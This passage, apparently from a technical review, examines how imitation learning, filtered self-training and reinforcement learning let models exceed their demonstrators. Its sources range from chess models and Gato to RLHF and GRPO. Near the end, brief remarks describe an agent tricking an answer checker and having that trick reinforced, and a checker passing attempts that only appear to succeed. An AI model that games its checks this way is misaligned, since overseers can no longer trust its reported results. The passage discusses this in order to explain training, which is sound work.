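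The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, sampled 100 alternative moves at a temperature of 1 for every move it had made, and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. Low temperature raised this estimate by only 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to 39.95%, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This pattern fits the idea that low temperature works like a vote among the players, because weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

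The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 is not just a noisy version of one rated 2000. They measured how varied the players' moves were in about 3,000 common positions from each dataset, and found less variety as the rating limit rose. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there were only three datasets and the positions came mainly from the start and end of games. A small network that is never given the board position may also be unable to play much above 1500, whatever data it is trained on.

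Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert. The ratings support that caution. The best of these models were slightly weaker than Stockfish's lowest level, which the researchers rated at 1552, and far weaker than the strongest level they used, which they rated at 2142.

### Pooling what different people know

The proof also assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to answer any question, but that assumption fails when people write mainly about what they know. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the resulting gain *skill selection* and the voting effect *skill denoising*.

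Skill selection can work even at a temperature of 1. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer has the opposite record. Each averages 60% over both fields. If each writes 80% of the texts in their own field, a model trained on both gets legal questions right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time, and does equally well on cryptography. It beats both of its sources without any change to its probabilities. For two demonstrators $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of gain requires

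$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_a(x)$ is the average reward of $a$'s answers to question $x$, and $g_a(x)$ is the probability that a recorded answer to $x$ came from $a$. In words, the better-informed demonstrator must tend to be the one who answers.

To test both effects, they took a network of facts with a realistic structure, replaced the names with fictional ones, and generated paragraphs by simulated writers who each knew only part of the network. They then trained GPT-2 on the paragraphs and had it complete facts from the full network.

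In the denoising test, every writer knew a random 20% of the facts and got the rest wrong. With 100 writers, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but not much more than 20% at a temperature of 1. The writers' wrong answers differed, so the correct answer was usually the most common even though only a fifth of them gave it. In the selection test, each writer's knowledge was concentrated in certain topics, and the researchers varied how strongly writers kept to the topics they knew. When enough writers kept to those topics, the model's accuracy came close to 100%, although each writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

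*Skill generalization*, the hardest case, requires an answer that none of the writers could give. For example, the question might be which river runs through an inventor's birthplace, when one writer knows only where the inventor was born and another knows only which river runs through that town. Abreu and colleagues tested this with a larger model, which had a billion parameters. It learned the single facts almost perfectly and also trained on up to 80,000 two-step questions that one writer could answer alone. On questions that combined two writers' knowledge, it reached 34% accuracy, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, and rewording the single facts in different ways raised it to 37%.

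Letting the model write down the intermediate answer, the town, raised its accuracy above 60%. Each step then requires a fact that some writer knew, so the problem becomes one of skill selection. The experiment shows that a predictor can answer questions that no single demonstrator could. But both facts were in the training data, and Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

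### Gato and its expert

Reed and colleagues fine-tuned Gato on recordings of another agent stacking blocks whose shapes Gato had not seen in training. Ten recorded runs were enough for Gato to match that agent, and with 100 or 1,000 runs it did better, both in simulation and on a real robot arm. With 5,000 runs, Gato's performance dropped slightly, though not far below the other agent's.

This result is weak evidence about whether imitation alone can surpass its source. For this experiment, Reed and colleagues stopped keeping only successful stacks and instead gave the model each run's return as an input, as Decision Transformer does. The demonstrator sometimes failed, and the return let the network distinguish its failures from its successes. Gato had also learned from runs filtered by score. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two kinds of selection from the effect of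 Gato's broad earlier training.

Earlier models that outperformed their demonstrators also relied on a measure of success. Decision Transformer did so on Seaquest when given a high target return, and WebGPT did so by using a reward model to choose among 64 answers. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues, which plays without search, remained weaker than the engine it copied.

### Does prediction demand more than writing?

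A separate argument concerns the ability a model needs to predict its demonstrators, rather than the score it gets by acting as they did. Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The author can pick 89 and 97, multiply them, and write "8633, 89, 97", but a model that has read only "8633" must factor the number to predict what comes next. With large enough primes, no known method could do this in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, while the author would still need only one multiplication.

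Yudkowsky also gives less artificial examples. The results section of a scientific paper reports experimental outcomes that its authors may not have been able to predict. People spend hours writing text that the model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation per token. Predicting human error can also take skill. An actor may know someone well enough to guess their mistakes and act them out without being prone to those mistakes. The training objective therefore continues to reward improvement after a model reaches human level.

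Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepted that conclusion in a reply but questioned its relevance to real models. He described a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, encrypted with a strong cipher. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher. A program that wins a third of its games has not learned to do that, so the difficulty of perfect play is a poor guide to its ability. Jan Kulveit, another researcher who replied, made a similar point, arguing that a network will use its limited capacity where it reduces the loss most efficiently. The most efficient way to predict a person's systematic errors may be to reproduce the thinking that causes them, while random errors are hardly worth trying to predict.

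Christiano also described two ways a model could reach a useful conclusion, such as how a news story will end. It could predict the ending directly, using patterns that no person has noticed, or it could predict what a person would write while thinking the matter through, including the conclusion. The second method copies human reasoning steps, which work for the same reasons they do for people. Christiano expected this method to be more useful for most economically important tasks, at least for models well short of perfect prediction. The jump from 37% to over 60% when the model of Abreu and colleagues wrote down its intermediate step is a small example of how much such steps can help.

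Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, Tom Shlomi, noted that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If the records of chess games named the winner first, a user could prompt a good enough predictor with a win for White and have it generate White's moves. This is return conditioning in ordinary language, and it could produce better play than any in the records. It would also have the weaknesses of return conditioning, since a win can come from the opponent's blunder.

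A predictor is therefore not limited to human ability in principle, but the argument doesn't show how far training will take it. One reader, reviewing *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, called the question of a model trained only on human text "academic in 2024", because developers were by then also using synthetic data and human feedback.

### The case for experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the strongest claim that imitation has a practical limit. David Silver, a lead researcher on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, expect imitation of people to reproduce many human abilities competently, but not to reach superhuman ability across many important subjects. They argue that existing human data can't contain theorems and technologies that aren't yet known, and that any fixed method of generating synthetic data will fall behind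 as the agent improves. They conclude that agents must learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses a thought experiment to illustrate the limits of imitation. An agent trained on human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making predictions and checking them against the world. An agent that only imitates their reasoning cannot find the errors it inherits.

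Silver and Sutton make a similar objection to rewards based on human ratings. If an expert judges a plan before anyone has tried it, the agent can't learn strategies that the expert underrates. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of the agent's actions. A fitness assistant's reward might depend on a user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor's on exam results. A person's report that a cake tasted good also counts as grounded, because the person has eaten it.

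Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started from about 100,000 proofs based on human work, then generated another 100 million through reinforcement learning, with a program checking each step. In 2024, AlphaProof and a second DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, together reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof did better than systems that relied on human data. They also cite DeepSeek-R1, a language model whose developers rewarded correct solutions instead of showing it how to solve problems. These successes show that feedback can take a system well beyond its first examples, but not that imitation would have failed with the same effort, because the systems compared differed in more than their source of feedback.

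The claim about human data also leaves out part of Yudkowsky's argument. Human texts record experiments, accidents and market prices, so they contain information about the world that their authors didn't fully understand. A model might find a pattern that no scientist has noticed across thousands of published results. But it could only use experiments that people had chosen to run and report, and it couldn't test its own idea.

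Results from 2025 and 2026 mostly support Silver and Sutton on agents that act. The game-playing imitators NitroGen and *Pixels to Play* play competently but have not been shown to outperform skilled people. SIMA 2 overtook experienced players on a set of tasks in a new game, but only after practicing in that game. A language model scored its practice attempts, so the feedback did not come purely from the environment. Imitation can also leave an agent less adaptable than its teacher, as Mészáros and colleagues found when their chess transformer faced unfamiliar goals.

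Learning from experience alone also has limits. Yu and colleagues turned to human tutorials because a computer-use agent explores too little on its own. Imitation gave the agent a broad range of behavior to start from, and feedback then identified which attempts had worked. Starting with feedback would fail on most computer tasks, because an agent that clicks at random would almost never finish one and so would receive almost no reward.

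Silver and Sutton's proposed agents would closely fit the reward-maximizer picture, since they would choose their steps to maximize long-term success. The reward could change in response to users' satisfaction, so people could correct a badly chosen goal before it did much harm. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that an adjustable reward doesn't guarantee alignment, that people would have fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that no longer reason in human terms may be harder to interpret.

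### What selects the better behavior

In most of these cases, a step other than minimizing the prediction loss favors good behavior over bad. These steps differ most importantly in whether they use a measure of success.

| Gain over the demonstrators | What favors the better behavior | Measure of success? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess models reaching about 1500 | Low temperature keeps the most common move | No |
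| Simulated writers with different specialties | Writers keep mostly to topics they know | No |
| Questions that combine two writers' facts | Nothing beyond the network's own generalization | No |
| Gato's block stacking | A filter on scores and returns given as input | Yes |
| WebGPT's preferred answers | A reward model picks the best of 64 | Yes |
| SIMA 2 in a new game | Training on scored attempts | Yes |

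The first three rows show what imitation has achieved without such a measure. It can remove scattered errors, bring together knowledge from many people and, less reliably, combine facts that no single person knew all of. No model in these experiments discovered a strategy that was missing from its demonstrators' combined knowledge. Even so, a system that knew what every specialist knows and made few of their mistakes would outperform any single person at a great many tasks.

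People had also done some selecting before the data reached the model. Chess players try to win, and authors discard bad drafts and publish experiments that worked. As a result, common moves and statements are often good, and voting would help little if they weren't. The model can benefit from this effort without representing a reward. Its improved outputs can then train another model, which starts from the better behavior and can improve on it if another round of selection follows.

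## Filtered and repeated imitation as reinforcement learning

A model can produce its own training data. An engineer lets it attempt a task many times, keeps the successful attempts, and trains it to imitate them with the ordinary prediction loss. This loss contains no reward. Gato's loss didn't either, though its training data had been filtered to remove runs below 80% of the expert's return. But when the model generates the attempts itself, the update points in the same direction as the most basic update in reinforcement learning.

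### The same gradient

RL looks for the policy $\pi_\theta$ with the highest average reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_x \pi_\theta(x) R(x)$, where $x$ is a complete attempt, $R(x)$ its reward and $\theta$ the network's weights. Each training step follows the gradient, the direction in which $J$ rises fastest. Because $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, the gradient is an average over the model's own attempts:

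$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

This is the policy gradient. The REINFORCE algorithm estimates it from samples and raises the log-probability of each attempt in proportion to its reward.

Now let the reward be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The failures drop out of the average. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, what remains is

$$\nabla J = p \cdot \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(x) \mid \text{success}\big]$$

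The average on the right is the direction in which a model moves when it clones its own successes, so the factor $p$ changes only the length of the step. At a success rate of 26%, the cloning step is about four times as long as the reinforcement learning step, but a lower learning rate can cancel the difference. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) makes the related point that if a sampling method produces every rewarded attempt more often by the same factor, the gradient grows by that factor and keeps its direction.

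The identity is exact only when the attempts come from the current policy and the engineer keeps every success. After one update, the saved successes come from a slightly older policy. Keeping only one solution per problem, for example, gives hard problems more weight than RL would.

Cloning an expert differs because the model didn't produce the answers. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) treats this case as a policy gradient too. The implied reward is one divided by the model's probability of giving the expert's answer, and zero for any other answer. An expert answer that the model would give once in a thousand attempts therefore has an implied reward of 1,000. This makes cloning good at teaching unfamiliar answers, which RL would seldom encounter, but it can make training unstable.

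### A lower bound for fixed data

In practice, engineers usually train for many steps on one saved batch. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this still raises a lower bound on the RL objective. Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the batch. The new policy's average reward is also a weighted average over the old attempts:

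$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\mu(x)}\,R(x)\right]$$

For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; p_\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x) \mid \text{success}\big] + C$$

where $p_\mu$ is the old policy's success rate and $C$ does not depend on $\theta$. The first term is the cloning objective, so lowering the cloning loss on the successes raises a floor under the average reward. The floor touches the true value when the new policy equals the old one. It drops further below as the two move apart, because $u$ and $1 + \log u$ are equal only at $u = 1$.

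Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving more weight to attempts that have become more likely under the current model. Their version reached 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that its original settings keep the weights between 0.2 and 1.8 to stop a few attempts from dominating.

Reweighting can also make a model worse. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) studied a method that multiplies the loss on each answer by the model's current probability of giving it. With 10,000 examples, the method averaged 27.8 on mathematics tests, compared with 16.7 for plain cloning. On medical questions, with a different model, it lowered the average from 31.4 before training to 29.2. The model had concentrated on answers that were already likely and drifted far from its starting point. Adding a penalty for that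 drift raised the medical average to 42.0.

### Four rounds in numbers

Suppose action A succeeds 80% of the time and action B 20%, and the model starts by choosing A 10% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, it tries A 100 times and succeeds 80 times, and tries B 900 times and succeeds 180 times. A makes up 80 of the 260 successes, so a model that imitates them exactly chooses A 31% of the time. Each round of filtering and imitation multiplies the odds of choosing A by 0.8/0.2 = 4.

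| Rounds completed | Chooses A | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 31% | 38% |
| 2 | 64% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% |
| 4 | 97% | 78% |

One round does the same thing as asking a return-conditioned model for success. It reweights each action by how often that action succeeded and then stops. After $k$ rounds with unlimited data, the policy is

$$\pi_k(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,p(a)^k$$

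where $\pi_0$ is the original policy and $p(a)$ is the chance that action $a$ succeeds. In the earlier example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, no requested return could make the model choose the good action more than half the time. A second round of filtering would raise that to 90% and a third to 99%.

Training longer on the first batch would not have the same effect. The lower bound for that batch peaks at 0.30, when the model chooses A 31% of the time and its actual success rate is 38%. If the model chooses A more often than that, the bound falls, because the model assigns less probability to the batch's many successes with B. Moving the peak requires new attempts, in which B is rarer.

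Repetition can't help an action that never occurs. If A started at a probability of one in a million, ten rounds would in theory raise it to about half. But only about one in a thousand batches of 1,000 attempts would contain A, so in practice the model would learn from B's successes alone. Kim and Barke saw a related failure when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems it seldom solved. Its few successes came from a small number of problems, and ordinary RL collapsed toward those.

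Guidance, such as a hint or the first lines of a solution, delayed or prevented the collapse when it produced more varied successes, but it also changes what the training optimizes. Kim and Barke give an example in which a model finds one correct solution 1% of the time and another 4% of the time, but with guidance finds them 10% and 2% of the time. Training on the guided successes without a correction is equivalent to giving the first solution a reward of 10 and the second a reward of 0.5, although both are correct. In one of their simulations, the guidance favored answers worth half a point over answers worth a full point, and uncorrected training got stuck at half a point. Weighting each attempt by the ratio of its unguided to its guided probability corrects for this, but for long texts the ratio varies so much that the updates become very noisy.

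### A method with many names

Reward-weighted regression, a 2007 method that builds on work from the 1990s, weights every attempt by its reward instead of sorting attempts into successes and failures. This matters when rewards differ in size. In the earlier example, the safe action always gave a reward of 5, and the gamble gave 10 a tenth of the time. A filter that keeps only returns of 10 would keep only gambles. Weighting by reward multiplies the odds of the safe action by five each round, because its average reward is 5 and the gamble's is 1.

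Expert iteration, introduced in 2017 for board games, trains a network to imitate the better moves that a search finds, then uses the improved network in the next search. Language-model researchers now also use the name for sampling and filtering without a tree search. STaR (2022) has a language model write out its reasoning and trains it on the reasoning that reached correct answers. ReST-EM (2023) also generates, filters and retrains. The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between reweighting data and fitting a model to it. Online Decision Transformer (2022) repeats return-conditioned training, adding new runs to the data labeled with the returns they earned.

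These methods all improve the data and then imitate it, but they differ in how they choose or weight the attempts. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) summarize the common idea in the title of a blog post, *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*.

This simplicity can make training more reliable. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) repeatedly trained a language model on its own best-of-16 answers, as scored by a reward model, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. It compared this method with PPO, using the same kind of reward, over about 100 runs with varied settings. Reward rose in 85% of the SuperHF runs and 15% of the PPO runs, and 37% of the PPO runs diverged. SuperHF took longer to train.

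Putta and colleagues, however, report that filtering and retraining tends to do worse than standard RL on text generation, particularly reasoning, and they found similar results with their web agents. The most likely reason is that filtering discards unsuccessful attempts.

### What the failures would add

With unlimited fresh attempts, discarding failures would do no harm. Giving them a reward of −1 instead of 0 doubles the average gradient without changing its direction, because probabilities sum to one and making successes more likely already makes failures less likely.

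In practice, engineers train on finite batches and reuse them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes two drawbacks of training only on successes, as STaR and ReST-EM do. On hard problems, most of the computation goes into attempts that the filter discards. Training on the remaining successes also keeps the model close to the policy that produced them, so it soon needs a new batch.

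Subtracting the loss on a saved batch's failures from the training objective eventually ruins the model. Cloning has a lowest possible loss, but this objective can keep improving forever as the model makes a recorded failure less likely. Le Roux and colleagues multiply each failure's influence by the ratio of its current probability to its old one, capped at 1, so a failure affects training less as the model becomes less likely to repeat it.

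In the first batch from the example, 720 of the 740 failures came from B. They are strong evidence against B, but the filter discards them. Cloning only the successes raises the probability of choosing A to 31%. Applying the rule from Le Roux and colleagues to the same 1,000 attempts, with a reward of −1 for failure, raises it to about 79%.

Their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter language model showed a similar advantage. On school mathematics problems, the naive method became much worse as the model moved away from the policy that had produced the data, and PPO stopped improving, while their method kept improving. With several rounds and carefully selected data, 8-billion-parameter models matched a 70-billion-parameter one.

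### When imitating outcomes makes a policy worse

Relabeling, which RoboCat's training used, is another way to learn from failed attempts. Each attempt is treated as a success at whatever it achieved, and the model learns to imitate the attempt when given that outcome as its goal.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, showed that this can lower performance. They split the method into two steps. For a state $s$, an action $a$ and a goal $e$, the steps are

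$$\bar\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_e \beta(a \mid s,e)\,p(e \mid s), \qquad \pi(a \mid s,e) \propto Q(s,a,e)\,\bar\beta(a \mid s)$$

The first step, in the left-hand equation, averages the old policy $\beta$ over all the goals it was pursuing in that state. The second step, in the right-hand equation, gives more weight to actions with a higher probability $Q$ of reaching the goal $e$. The second step always improves on the average, but the average can be much worse than the old policy.

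Suppose a robot throws balls at two baskets. It always aims at the basket named in its instruction and hits it 80% of the time; the rest land in the other basket. An engineer relabels each throw with the basket it landed in. Of the balls in the left basket, 20% came from throws aimed at the right one. A robot trained on these labels therefore aims at the wrong basket 20% of the time, and its success rate falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Another round of relabeling and training leaves the rate at 68%.

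Filtering would have avoided the problem. If the engineer keeps only throws that landed in the basket named in the instruction, all of them were aimed correctly, and the robot stays at 80%. Relabeling causes the problem when the training data mix attempts at different goals. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that when the agent always pursues the same goal, relabeling is equivalent to reward-weighted regression, which does improve the policy.

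In their counterexample, which has a continuous action and two goals, one round lowers the return by about 13%. They also proved that in some environments each further round makes the policy worse, and that more data or a larger network would not help. The averaging does no harm if different goals lead the agent to different states, and it can help if the goals call for similar actions. It is most likely to hurt when an agent pursues many goals from the same states and chance affects the results.

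### A KL penalty as Bayesian updating

Developers who train a language model with RL often limit how far it can move from the pretrained model $\pi_0$. They maximize the reward $r(x)$ minus a penalty, the KL divergence from $\pi_0$ times a positive number $\beta$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under this objective is a Bayesian update of the pretrained model. Writing out the divergence gives

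$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator on the right is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z$, gives

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

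The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ in place of the likelihood. In control as inference, the evidence is an imaginary observation that the behavior was optimal, which is more likely when the reward is higher. Its log-likelihood is $r(x)/\beta$ plus a constant. This is why Janner and colleagues could replace log-probabilities with rewards in the Trajectory Transformer's search. The formula that Kumar and colleagues used to choose target returns in 2019 has the same form.

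Filtering for success is a Bayesian update too, with success as the evidence. Filtering and RL match exactly if the reward is the logarithm of an action's success probability. Since $p(a)^k = e^{k \log p(a)}$, $k$ rounds of perfect filtering produce the same policy as RL with that reward and $\beta = 1/k$. Each extra round weakens the implied penalty. Putta and colleagues make the same point informally, noting that only the number of training rounds limits the drift.

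The larger $\beta$ is, the more the result resembles the pretrained model. Suppose A earns a reward of 0.8 and B earns 0.2, and the pretrained model chooses A 10% of the time. The best policy chooses A 17% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no output can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was. That limit is about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 485 million for $\beta = 0.05$, so a weak penalty can make even very rare outputs common.

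As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the output with the highest reward. If several outputs tie, they split it in proportion to their probabilities under the pretrained model. A model trained this way to write jokes would always tell the same joke. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly. Milder versions are common in practice, where maximizing reward has made generated text more repetitive and less fluent.

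Korbak and colleagues conclude that RL is a poor framework for training language models, because RL without a KL penalty makes the output degenerate, while methods that fit a target distribution without RL work well. Their argument is a good reason to keep the penalty, but the target $\pi^*$ still depends on the reward, and with a small $\beta$ it is close to what a pure maximizer would produce. They also acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain some measured regularities, such as reward growing with the square root of the KL divergence.

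The Bayesian view clarifies how different methods can approximate the same policy, $\pi^*$. An engineer can change the network's parameters, or leave them alone and select among the network's outputs at run time. Weighted imitation can also aim at $\pi^*$. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves that training on weighted samples fits a policy proportional to the sampler's probability times the sample's weight. If the pretrained model supplies the samples and each has weight $e^{r(x)/\beta}$, that policy is $\pi^*$.

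### Asking a robot for better actions

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^*_{0.6}$, found a way to use a robot's failures without subtracting them. Their robot model, from Physical Intelligence, is a VLA that produces movements by flow matching. Exact log-probabilities are hard to compute for such a model, so policy-gradient methods are awkward to apply. Weighted imitation is easier, but it largely ignores the poor attempts. They chose to condition on advantage instead, as Kumar and colleagues had done with small networks in 2019. The procedure has five steps:

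1. Robots attempt the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an expert takes control to correct a mistake.
2. A separate value network learns to predict, from the camera images and the instruction, how many steps remain until the task is done. Failed attempts count as very long ones.
3. A program uses these predictions to estimate the advantage of each recorded action and compares it with a threshold for the task.
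4. The robot model trains on all the data, good and bad, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" placed before each action. Expert corrections always count as positive.
5. When the robot works, its input always includes "Advantage: positive".

Suppose the value network predicts that 400 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 320. The robot used 50 steps to get 80 steps closer to the end, so its actions had an advantage of 30 steps. If it had dropped a shirt and the prediction had risen to 450, the advantage would have been −100.

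Amin and colleagues first applied the labels to tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of each task, and then ran one or more rounds of practice. In each round they added the new attempts to the data and retrained both networks, starting from the pretrained versions because continuing from the previous round could let the model drift.

The tasks were folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso with a commercial machine. Practice more than doubled successful completions per hour for espresso and for a varied set of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final model succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. A robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours.

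Some of this improvement came from the expert corrections. To test practice alone, Amin and colleagues ran two rounds of folding T-shirts and shorts with 300 unaided attempts in each, and output per hour rose by 50%. In a stricter test, a shirt counted as folded only if the collar faced up, and it started in a position from which the model often folded it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. In box assembly, output fell after the first round and doubled only after the second, although experts had intervened in more than a third of the attempts.

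They also trained models on the same data with PPO and with advantage-weighted regression, a later relative of reward-weighted regression. Both produced far fewer completed folds per hour. The regression method succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly. PPO was not designed for saved data and needed very small updates to remain stable on it, so the comparison is weak evidence of how PPO would do with fresh attempts.

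When running, the robot imitates the kind of action that had a positive label in training, without using the value network or comparing possible actions. Optimization happens during training, when the value network sorts the actions, and each new round raises the standard for what counts as better. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to mark the results, make corrections and reset the scene. The robot also finds new solutions only through randomness in its behavior or an expert's intervention, so it depends on a good starting policy.

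### Filtered imitation up to a plateau

CUA-Master, a computer-use agent that Yu and colleagues described in November 2026, combines filtered imitation with a final stage of reinforcement learning. Its base model scored 54.6 on OSWorld Verified and 1.3 on Agents' Last Exam.

The first three rounds used imitation alone, adding about 63,000, 38,000 and 14,000 tasks with successful recordings. If an attempt failed or took too many steps, another model identified where it had gone wrong, and the agent retried from just before that point with a description of the problem. Only the most efficient successful version went into the training data. This method produced a successful recording for 49.8% of tasks that combined 40 basic operations in three applications, compared with 14.6% when each retry started from the beginning.

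After each round, Yu and colleagues collected more data for the applications and kinds of task the model still failed at. They then retrained from the original base model on all the data so far, for the same reason as the robotics team. Choosing new tasks this way is a further kind of selection, since it directs training toward the agent's current weaknesses.

The gains from imitation eventually slowed, and the team switched to RL on about 12,000 of the best tasks. The agent attempted each task eight times, and training compared the results, so failures now counted against the actions that led to them. RL added about 15 points on each of the two hardest benchmarks, OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam. This improvement fits the account of what filtering leaves out, since the RL stage used fresh attempts and learned from failures. But the tasks were also selected for quality, so the change of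 method may not explain all of the improvement.

Yu and colleagues also tested a more closed version of the loop, in which the model from each round did the annotation for the next, but the model improved only a little. Stronger outside models gave larger gains when used as annotators, so the results depended on which model prepared the tasks and recordings as well as on the filter. A checking program can also pass an attempt that only appears to succeed. Filtered imitation will then copy that attempt, just as RL would reward it.

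## Reinforcement learning on top of pretrained predictors

Yu and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning when imitation stopped improving their computer-use agent. Developers of language models likewise commonly pretrain a network to predict text, then train it further with an explicit reward. The reward first came from people's preferences, then from automatic checks of answers, and more recently from the results of long tasks.

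### Where the reward comes from

A pretrained language model continues text, but users want help with something. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues call this an objective mismatch in *RLHF Deciphered* (2024). Fine-tuning on examples of good answers reduces the mismatch, but for many requests, such as for a joke, nobody can write down what makes an answer good. People can still say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became known in 2017 as a way to train simulated robots and Atari players from such comparisons. OpenAI applied RLHF to language models from 2019 and used it in 2022 to train them to follow instructions.

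The comparisons train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. PPO then trains the language model to write answers with higher scores, usually with the KL penalty that Korbak and colleagues analyzed. As in best-of-$n$ sampling, the weak point is the reward model. Chaudhari and colleagues note that it can give badly wrong scores to unfamiliar texts.

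In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer instead. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) learned to write long chains of reasoning through rewards for correct final answers or for code that passed its tests. Researchers then trained agents that use tools in the same way. These agents may issue many commands and receive many replies before the program checks the result, as in the last training stage of CUA-Master.

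AI companies seldom publish how much of their computing power goes to RL, so the evidence on its share of frontier training is indirect. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that a growing share of studies from 2023 to 2025 combined the two methods, but a count of papers doesn't measure computing power. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) state in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, that the leading companies are still scaling up RL massively. The use of RL is clearly growing, but neither source supports a reliable estimate of its share of computing power.

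### One update, step by step

PPO needs a value network to judge whether an answer did better than expected. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a common alternative, compares several answers to the same question. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used the following batch sizes in their comparison of RL algorithms:

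1. The program picks 128 problems, and the model writes eight answers to each.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose two of the eight answers to one problem are correct.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
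4. The update makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage.
5. A limit stops the update from exploiting one batch too far. With a typical setting, a token in a correct answer earns nothing more once it has become 20% more likely than it was when the model wrote it.
6. The updated model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

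Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a model reasons badly but guesses right, the update reinforces the bad reasoning too. Similarly, if an agent works honestly for 90 steps and then tricks the checker, the update reinforces the trick along with the work.

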